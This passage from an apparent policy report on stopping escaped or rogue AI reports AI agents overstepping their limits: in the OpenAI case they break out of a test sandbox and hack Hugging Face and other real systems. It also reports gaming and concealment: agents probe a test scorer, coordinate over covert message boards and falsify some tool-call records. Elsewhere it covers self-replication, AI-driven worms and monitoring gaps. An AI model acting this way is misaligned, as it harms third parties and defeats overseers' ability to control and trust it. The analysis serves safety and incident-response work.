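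The evidence on that second question is mixed. Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, but only after training on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Zhang and colleagues gave models control of a group of servers and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. The UK institute, however, saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the measured ability rose. Models seem to do this in situations that researchers have built for the purpose, and it is still unclear whether everyday work ever produces such situations.

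Models have already gained unauthorized access to real systems. Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* quotes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In three incidents, models got out of their test environments and entered the live infrastructure of three different organizations. Anthropic describes break-ins but does not describe models copying their weights. Still, breaking into other systems is one stage of replication, and the models completed it on real systems that they weren't supposed to touch and that nobody had weakened for the test.

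The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence here than it would be for most harms, because a copy running quietly on a rented server would look like any other customer's model. It is still good evidence that no large, fast-growing population of copies exists, since someone would have noticed the traffic, but it is weaker evidence against the existence of a single copy.

### Cutting off machines, money and chips

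If copies do get loose, the mildest remaining measure is for cloud companies to switch off the machines the copies run on. This works well against a copy on a known machine and harms hardly anyone else. It becomes difficult when there are many copies in several countries. Palisade's chain involved three hosting companies and four countries in under three hours. To stop it midway, someone would have had to identify each machine, reach the right person at each company and persuade them that a customer's server was running an escaped AI system and not an ordinary one. A company that is unsure can cut off every customer whose machine looks similar, but AI businesses would bear most of the harm. Cloud companies cannot switch off hijacked machines outside their own data centres.

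Cutting off payments affects only copies that pay for their own computing. A stolen copy of a five-trillion-parameter model would need a steady income to cover several thousand dollars a day in costs, and banks and payment firms might be able to find and block that income. Qwen3.6-27B could run on $24 to $48 a day, which is small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary transactions. A copy that uses stolen machines, or has a human accomplice who pays for its servers, needs no income. Even when the measure works, it works slowly, because a server paid for through the end of the month keeps running until then.

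A more ambitious idea is to build licensing into AI chips. A chip would run at full speed only with a licence from its maker or a regulator, and the licence would expire unless they renewed it. Authorities could then disable a chip without knowing exactly where it was, but they would need to know which chip to disable. That would be hard with stolen hardware, because the licence holder would be the innocent owner.

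How quickly a copy can be stopped depends on the length of the licence. With a one-week licence, a copy could keep running for up to seven days after the decision to stop it, while Palisade's copies needed about an hour to produce another. Very short licences would fix this, but then a fault at the licensing office, or an attack on it, could shut down legitimate users such as hospitals and banks. Licensing also wouldn't stop copies running on chips already sold without it, or on television boxes. It might be most useful against the largest models, whose escape would be most worrying, because they need dozens of advanced chips working together.

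### RAND's three last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND examines what would be left if all of this failed. The paper assumes that an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It considers three options that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and with global effect. It excludes cutting power to individual data centres, which Vermeer considers too local for this scenario.

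The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics connected to them. Vermeer argues that this would make sense only if several doubtful assumptions were all true.

The pulse would have to damage the right equipment, and no one can know whether it would without trying it. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. A single explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and around 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to come one after another, with pauses of unknown length for the atmosphere to recover, and a system with copies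 elsewhere could respond during those pauses.

The damage would also have to hurt the AI system more than it hurt people. Power grids are among the things most likely to fail, and people would need power, computers and communications to fight whatever survived. If the system had backups or shielded hardware, the attack would mainly weaken the people fighting it. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look like a first strike. Vermeer finds the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

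A seemingly more proportionate option is to shut down the internet. In principle, a government could interfere with the systems that route traffic or translate website names into addresses, or physically disconnect important cables and exchanges. Vermeer expects formidable technical and logistical barriers because the internet has many redundant routes and no single owner. Even a partial shutdown would disrupt essential services wherever it took effect.

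Shutting down the network would also leave existing copies running, since copies like Palisade's carry their own weights and don't need a connection. It would stop them from spreading and coordinating, which would help if responders used the time to find them. But it would cut off the responders too, who need the network to share what they know and send out repairs. When the connection came back, any copy they had missed could start spreading again.

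The third option is to release specialized AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources. It is the only one of the three that targets the copies and leaves everything around them alone. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, predicts that something similar will become a normal part of the internet, with defensive agents acting as "white blood cells". Shakkottai and Srikant simulated a partial precedent, self-spreading patches that ended a worm outbreak within hours. Those patches all repaired one known flaw, however, whereas a rogue AI system can change its behaviour. A program able to enter any machine where a rogue copy might hide would also be a replicating AI system, and Vermeer, who calls the approach speculative, warns that people could lose control of the hunters as well.

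A government would have to choose among these options while unsure what was happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* crisis exercises, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the first things they needed was proper attribution, because the international response depended on who or what was behind the attack. The copies keep spreading while officials work that out.

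### What this means for acting early

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop a rogue system that has already spread around the world, and that prevention therefore matters most. Vermeer describes the study as preliminary, and it covers only three options, so it doesn't prove that nothing could work. Cloud companies, banks and chip makers could take milder measures with tolerable damage, but each of them reaches only some of the copies.

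Stopping a model becomes much harder and more disruptive once its weights leave the developer's machines. Before then, the developer can halt a suspicious transfer at the loss of some hours of service, and restart if the alarm was false. Afterwards, the developer depends on strangers in several countries for help, and a mistaken response disrupts people who never used the model. This favours stopping a transfer on weaker evidence than a developer would want for most other shutdowns. The case is strongest for very capable closed models and weaker for a system that is only behaving oddly on the developer's own machines, where milder steps still work and waiting is less risky.

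For open-weight models, the comparable moment is the release of the weights. A developer that wants to know whether its model can replicate has to find out before then.

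## AI-driven computer worms and other fast cyberattacks

The fastest worms on record spread without AI. Slammer infected more than 75,000 machines in 2003, most of them within ten minutes. Reaching that many machines from one takes about 16 doublings, so infections doubled at least every 37 seconds on average. At that rate, one infection becomes 1,000 in about six minutes. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a 2026 study from the research group GovAI, Halstead and Righetti note that Slammer carried no destructive code and did its damage by flooding networks with traffic.

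WannaCry, which broke out on 12 May 2017, was slower but far more harmful. It encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports more than 300,000 infected computers in 150 countries and about $4 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worm infected 230,000 machines in the first seven hours and caused $1 billion to $4 billion in damage. They also give a doubling time of about 1.2 hours, but at that rate infections would grow only 57-fold in seven hours. To reach 230,000, the worm must have either spread much faster at first or started from about 4,000 machines.

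The outbreak ended largely through luck. As *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022) explains, each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. About seven hours into the attack, a security researcher analysing the worm registered the address for a small fee, and most new copies stopped at once. It is still unclear why the worm's creators included the check. According to *Ransomware* (2022), computers on which the worm had already got past the check stayed encrypted, and a decryption tool appeared only a week later. Some network operators may also have blocked the address as suspicious, which would have kept the worm running on their networks.

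In Halstead and Righetti's simplest projection, another six hours would have brought the total to about 8 million machines. That is probably too high, because it assumes that nobody had installed Microsoft's two-month-old patch and that nobody took machines offline. But it gives an idea of how much damage a few hours' delay can do.

NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. Russian state hackers spread it through an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. It spread within an organization's network but not between organizations, and this design seems to have limited its reach more than any countermeasure did. It still infected perhaps 670,000 machines and caused around $10 billion in damage, some of it far from Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had the accounting program on a single computer in its Ukrainian operation. *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems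 and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) puts Maersk's lost revenue at over $200 million.

Shutting systems down during the attack didn't always help. Ukraine's post office tried it after discovering the NotPetya worm, which still infected 70% of its computers. Maersk nearly lost all its data, but one backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the worm arrived.

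### Why such worms are rare

Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms, 15 of them from 1999 to 2008. Individual hackers launched several of the early ones. Microsoft then began to patch Windows regularly and by default, email providers got better at filtering infected messages, and amateurs largely stopped launching worms.

According to Halstead and Righetti, amateurs now lack an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite one needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least an administrator's powers, and works against more than 10 million systems. The main evidence that this is the bottleneck is what happened after April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within eleven weeks, North Korea had used them in WannaCry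 and Russia had used them in NotPetya.

The leak is weaker evidence than it appears. Anyone could download the exploits, but both users were states with experienced hacking units, and no criminal group launched a comparable worm. Either those groups didn't want to, or some other part of the work was still too hard for them.

To estimate the risk, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class *i*, they multiply the chance that it could launch a data-destroying worm in a given year by the chance that it would want to. If the product is pᵢ and an attack causes damage D, the expected damage from the year's first attack is

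(1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)) × D.

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. They then estimate how much the expected damage would rise if an open-weight AI model with no safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit within three months. Their calculation gives an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

They also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In the summer of 2025, 21 of the 33 people invited responded, including 8 experts. A second wave that winter had 17 respondents, only 4 of them experts. The figures below come from the first wave and concern worms that destroy or encrypt data.

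| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, with no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, if AI lets many more hackers develop elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, if AI lets many more hackers develop elite exploits | $67 billion | $33 billion |

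The relative increases are more believable than the dollar amounts. Halstead and Righetti themselves find it implausible that damage without AI progress would be as high as the experts estimated, which is about ten times the level based on past attacks. The experts were people who were easy to reach, and there were so few that one or two different answers could move the median a good deal.

The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives both years in each case). Halstead and Righetti write that these forecasts "now appear conservative". They cite Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave only to about 150 vetted organizations for defensive work. Mythos turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice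 in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti found no exploit with all four elite features among the Mythos exploits they reviewed, but they can't rule out that an open-weight model of that strength, without safeguards, would meet their condition.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

Halstead and Righetti left out worms that can change their methods after release. Guan and colleagues built one that needs no elite exploit. It runs on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. The model looks for a weakness in each machine the worm reaches and devises an attack tailored to that machine.

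Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times in their isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it had copied itself to 20 machines by the end. Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. But the copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed, and some later attempts worked.

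A single patch would have protected a computer against WannaCry's exploit, but it would do much less against this worm, because the machines in the test had different weaknesses and the model could try another approach when one failed. Some of the weaknesses were careless settings or default passwords, which a software update often can't fix. The worm could also exploit flaws that weren't in the model's training data. Guan and colleagues added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after that data ended. Given the published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

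The network was an easy target, though. Every machine had at least one weakness, each could reach all the others, and none ran software to detect or block intruders. In the main experiment, the worm also used a shared pool of chips instead of setting up its model on captured machines. In a separate test, it succeeded at that setup in 69% of 32 attempts. A real outbreak might therefore take longer than the five days this worm needed to reach half of the network.

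Guan and colleagues also made the worm weaker than it could have been by giving it no means of hiding and not using the strongest model available. Much of its slowness comes from the hundreds of model calls each target requires, and these calls will get faster as chips and models improve.

Guan and colleagues expect that even basic barriers between parts of a network would greatly limit the worm. Cleaning infected machines a few at a time would work less well, because the surviving copies keep spreading and can reinfect the cleaned ones.

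### Break-ins that take hours

Human attackers using AI can move quickly even without a worm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours. A third attacker targeted roughly 30 AI companies in four days.

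Mandiant puts the median time to notice an intruder at ten days, so a three-hour break-in could end more than a week before anyone starts looking for it.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it gives no times for similar attacks without AI, so the cases can't show how much time the AI saved. People still picked the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, and in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. But Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operations and people stepped in at only four to six points.

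AI also shortens the time between a patch and the first attack on machines that don't have it yet. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, but working out how to exploit it used to take them days or weeks. Halstead and Righetti report a test in which Mythos wrote trial exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws. The first was ready 31 minutes after the patch came out.

Attackers can also use AI to keep up with new defences. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's report had agents check whether security products recognized its malware and rebuild the malware if they did. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to recognize a new tool, but such automation could remove much of that time.

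### What cutting off the model achieves

If an attack runs through the developer's service, cutting off access ends the model's part in it. The attackers in Anthropic's report used the developer's service, as did the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Blocking one account affects few other people, so a developer can reasonably do it on thin evidence and without trying milder steps first. When a break-in takes three hours, the developer may not have time for milder steps.

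The developer may not know which account to block. Anthropic found attackers using stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at that customer's expense. One group of criminals used a victim's key to run attacks for roughly three weeks. A lone activist ran a whole campaign on stolen keys for a month, mixing the campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners. Another attacker automatically switched to a victim's keys after obtaining them. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it, and an attacker with more keys, or with keys from several AI companies, can carry on. Even after a quick block, the attacker keeps any data and passwords already taken.

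Cutting off access to a model can't stop malware that the model helped write but that runs without it. Anthropic's report describes Chinese-speaking operators who used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment. One automated process found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts, but a ban can't delete exploits from the operators' computers. The restriction would have to come earlier, either from the model refusing the work or from the developer limiting who gets access.

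Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about two such policies. One was to keep the model closed and train it to refuse, and the other was to give vetted defenders four months with it before releasing the weights. The median respondent expected each policy to lower the risk compared with immediate open release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted four months would be enough, and respondents generally thought skilled attackers would get around the refusals.

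Even after the malware exists, an AI developer that can tell from its records which flaw the attackers found can still warn the company that makes the software. The NSA gave Microsoft such a warning in early 2017, and Microsoft released a patch in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

If an attack runs on an open-weight model, the developer cannot cut off the attacker's access to it. Guan and colleagues call refusals, filters and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to their worm, which runs its model on captured machines. Only others can take effective measures, mainly the owners of networks and the companies that make the software on them.

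A single attack can combine these arrangements. Someone might develop malware with a closed model and run it with an open one. Guan and colleagues also point out that a future worm could use API keys it finds on captured machines. Blocking those keys would weaken the worm but not stop it.

### AI on the defenders' side

There is good evidence that the same abilities already help defenders. Halstead and Righetti report that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. In two weeks with Mozilla, it found 14 serious flaws in Firefox, about a fifth as many as Mozilla had fixed in the previous year. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Software companies can also use such models to check their products before release, which attackers can't prevent.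 Halstead and Righetti think this could start to favour defenders within 6 to 12 months of a new model's release, as checked software replaces older versions.

The history of worms offers some support for this optimism. The outbreaks of the early 2000s pushed companies to improve their security, and major worms became rare. Modern security software can also detect when a machine suddenly starts probing others on its network, even if nobody has seen the worm before.

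The main difficulty is getting patches installed, which AI has so far done less to speed up. In data from 2008 to 2014, half of users took around 100 days. People can be much faster when they are worried. During attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80% of the servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23. But ten days is a long time if attackers need only 31 minutes to write an exploit, and a worm can do great damage by infecting a small share of vulnerable machines. WannaCry infected 230,000 computers, about 0.06% of the roughly 400 million that had been vulnerable before the patch.

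Halstead and Righetti conclude that new models with these skills probably raise the risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months, unless governments or companies find ways to get patches installed faster. They consider the longer-term effect ambiguous, since it depends partly on whether AI keeps finding new flaws in software already in use and on how much new software people write. This seems a fair reading of thin evidence. It also suggests that a head start helps defenders little unless it leaves them time to install fixes as well as find flaws.

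Patching offers less protection against a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built, because the worm can also exploit careless settings. They suggest adapting the same technology to search an organization's own network for weaknesses and repair them. They also want software that tests patches automatically. Organizations often delay a patch to make sure it won't break a working system, but a worm may arrive while they wait.

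## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. The case differs from the worms in the previous section, which people wrote, and from most of the AI evidence, which comes from laboratories. OpenAI later published the times of most of the important events, including its own decisions, so the case shows how long a well-resourced company took to notice, understand and stop its own agents.

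The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, but it could install software from Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted internally. The agents got out of the sandbox through Artifactory. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and a smaller part came from a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out but did not fully escape, so a shutdown would have stopped them at any point.

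### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The problems began during training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. By 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorized internet access.

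On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool detected scanning on the internal network and raised an alert. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents kept their access for another week, until the volume of their activity brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July (all times are UTC). WIRED points out that the company hasn't explained why the alert took so long. Responders took the service offline, had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July, removed the agents' shared login and blocked the route to administrator access. The rebuild also happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI thought it had fixed the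 problem, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and that afternoon they had a new message board. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and shared them. Early the next morning, agents extracted internal data from Hugging Face, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one of its machines. In under 13 hours they went from that machine to administrator access across several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face has reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions between 9 and 13 July, roughly 160 an hour.

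Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data were affected.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI received its first alert since the restart, about unusual activity in accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 and had blocked all new ones by 20 July. That day they also asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen logins they had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that this was how OpenAI found out that the attacker was its own test.

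By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family and locked its weights, but the shutdown wasn't quite complete. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. It also paused some training of models meant for release. Although OpenAI owned all the machines involved and had already decided to act, it took ten days from the alert to find the last running version.

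### What the agents wanted

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

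Recruitment was fast, with more than 50 agents joining within a few hours of the first message. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack got going, over 90% joined in. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so they were not replicating, but the effect for responders was similar because one agent's discovery soon became available to hundreds.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret text that counts as proof of success, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026)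 had said the motive was to obtain test solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the text, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

This matters for the response because agents pursuing a better score have no particular reason to resist a shutdown. Something close to a natural experiment occurred early on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not establish. By that morning, every central coordinator of the attack that they had identified was gone. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although the agents' failure to learn anything useful about the scorer probably contributed. Ending runs evidently reduced the attack, but the remaining agents went on to download Hugging Face's source code in the early hours of 13 July.

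OpenAI set the period and questions for the investigation, and excluded its own response and the break-in to its own systems. The researchers spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI tools that they say were often unreliable. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford argues in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. The findings are good evidence about what the agents did, but the public mostly depends on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew and decided.

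### Where the time went

The intervals below follow from the times in OpenAI's technical report.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Team sees disallowed internet access → first command on a Hugging Face machine | about 46 days |
| Alert of 27 June → first command | 14 days |
| Agents regain internet access → first command | 88 hours |
| One Hugging Face machine → administrator access across clusters | under 13 hours |
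| First command → alert at OpenAI | 7.8 days |
| Alert at OpenAI → first runs stopped | 5.6 hours |
| Alert at OpenAI → last known checkpoint shut down | 10 days |

The first stop came 281 hours after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and 276 of those hours passed before any alert. Measured from that point, detection accounts for 98% of the response delay. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but they did not run on these evaluations. The alert was about a second break-in, into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says contributed nothing to the first. Without that second break-in, the company might have learned about its agents from Hugging Face.

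Measured from 26 May instead, the delay before anyone stopped the runs for good was 54 days. Very little of that time was spent detecting the behaviour. Staff noticed it at about the time it began, and people at OpenAI had seen the message board twice before the July outage.

Much of the delay came from not recognizing what these sightings meant. The responders of 27 June had found the message board and learned that it was being used to reach other systems. But when Artifactory failed a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know the board existed. "We weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point," Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a post that WIRED quotes. The leaders treated the outage as a break-in to one service and repaired that service, which was reasonable given what they knew.

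OpenAI's decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to resume on 7 July both stand out, though the second has attracted less attention. Before resuming, OpenAI had in effect paused its cyber evaluations. Staff had taken the compromised service offline, and nobody outside the company was waiting for it to come back. The pause ended after about two days because responders had closed the routes they knew of. Under Gruetzemacher's scheme, responders keep a restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, but OpenAI had verified only that one flaw was gone.

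Carrying out a decision took much less time. On 5 July, responders brought up a rebuilt service just under five and a half hours after opening the incident. On 19 July, they took slightly longer to get from the alert to the first stopped runs. Both responses took somewhat longer than the four hours per step in the timing model.

Even so, in the hours between the alert and the first stop on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took over an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. Some of these agents ran on a different model and in a separate test from earlier agents, but got in with a signing key that the earlier agents had left behind. Stopping a run therefore does not undo its work if agents in the next run can find what it left. Responders spent the first hours of 20 July removing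 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made and disabling the parts of Artifactory that held the message board.

### Too fast, or ignored too long?

OpenAI's agents moved quickly, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses this speed and calls for safeguards that work at the agents' pace. On this reading, the harm outran a graduated response. OpenAI began with observation in May and June, then imposed a partial restriction on 5 July by removing a login and blocking some routes. The agents were back on the internet 47 hours after the rebuilt service started, and three and a half days later they were running commands on someone else's machines. The attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost a week by the time OpenAI reached the last step.

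The timeline fits this reading only for the final stage. At its pace of about five and a half hours per action, OpenAI could have taken 16 steps between the agents' return to the internet and their first command at Hugging Face, but only two between that command and administrator access. A team that was watching on 8 July could therefore have escalated slowly and still prevented the break-in, while one that first noticed on the afternoon of 11 July would have had to go almost directly to stopping the agents. OpenAI took no steps in those days because nobody there knew that anything was wrong.

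The other reading is that warning signs appeared weeks before the breach and nobody treated them as grounds to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes this view, and OpenAI concedes much of it. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its summary published the same day uses "should" instead of "could".

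The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that outside security researchers called the attack loud, considered its techniques old and said that someone should have stopped it. They spoke a week after the first disclosure, about a month before the technical report described several previously unknown flaws that the agents had found and used. It therefore seems unfair to call the techniques old, though "loud" is better supported because the agents had crashed the service they were hiding in.

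Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents also used a nearly dormant German wiki as a message board for about two months, making more than 15,000 edits, many of them tips on cheating in tests. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly, but only after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. Independent researchers who studied the edits infer that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, a mild restriction failed here too, and a shutdown worked. Nolan gives no date for the visits, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI knew about the wiki before it restarted its evaluations in July.

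The evidence of 27 June was enough to justify stopping the run, given how little harm a mistaken stop would have done. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were talking to one another and had found a path through the network. The usual argument for escalating step by step hardly applied, because no customer or hospital depended on the run, and a false alarm would only have wasted some computing time and delayed research. Still, the June decision was probably more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. ExploitGym tests whether models can hack, so an agent that scans a network during the test may look like it is doing its job, and the responders couldn't know that the same behaviour would reach another company two weeks later.

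It is less certain that a stop on 27 June would have prevented the attack. The research model was trained while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. A new run of the same model might well have looked for another way out, as the runs after 7 July did. Ending one run would have helped only if OpenAI had kept the test off until it understood why the agents were communicating and had checked that the sandbox could contain them.

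The second reading therefore explains more of what happened, while the first explains why the failure was so serious. OpenAI had several weeks of slack, followed by a stage that left only hours to respond, and it did not know that the slack had run out.

### The monitoring OpenAI has now

OpenAI writes that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even at the pace of 19 July, responders would then have been stopping runs within six hours of the page, at least 18 hours before the breach.

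The claim is plausible, since the agents were often blunt in their written reasoning. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked login, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on. But OpenAI tested the monitoring on an incident it had already studied closely. It says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour in its reviews of past runs. Monitors tuned on one incident may do less well on the next if it looks different. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitoring. Nearly every transcript in a hacking test contains something alarming, and staff would stop taking alerts seriously if too many were false.

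Agents may also learn to hide what they do. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls (records of an agent's actions) that the agent had falsified. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the falsifications the investigators noticed were small tests, and the agents showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. That last point is reassuring only as long as models keep reasoning openly. According to Nolan, OpenAI's evaluations of its later model Astra found that the chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

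The larger doubt is how responders would have acted on an earlier page. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, investigated it competently and left the run going. If they had responded the same way to an earlier page in July, it might have changed nothing, though it would have prevented the break-in if they had acted as they did on 19 July. So the monitoring claim holds only if there is also a rule for responding to alerts. OpenAI has since adopted one that expects responders to pause activity they can't clear within 30 minutes.

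### How Anthropic and the UK institute noticed theirs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review began on 23 July and that Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, as soon as it saw transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, which together involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

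The two victim organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. The fastest detection was automatic and came from a third party, a public software registry that removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it. By then, 15 systems had already run the package. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

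Anthropic stopped everything less than a day after it suspected a problem, without waiting to work out how serious it was. It had the advantage of knowing what had just happened to OpenAI.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the shortest delay of the three. Its agents had internet access by design, and between 25 and 28 July some of them took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models and ended every run within one hour of the alert. OpenAI took more than five hours just to begin, though its system was far larger, and AISI had only 122 runs in the whole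 exercise.

AISI responded quickly after the alert, but that doesn't make up for the three days before it. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation live, and general network security caught the agent because the agent used an unusual channel. If it had sent its data over an ordinary web connection, AISI might have found out as late as Anthropic did.

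## If-then commitments tied to what a model can do

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all had to decide what to do after something had gone wrong. A developer can make part of that decision months earlier through an if-then commitment, which is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated condition is met. In most published commitments the condition is a capability trigger, which concerns what a model can do and which the developer checks before any harm occurs. An incident trigger instead concerns what a running system is doing. A tripwire is a trigger of either kind with a response decided in advance.

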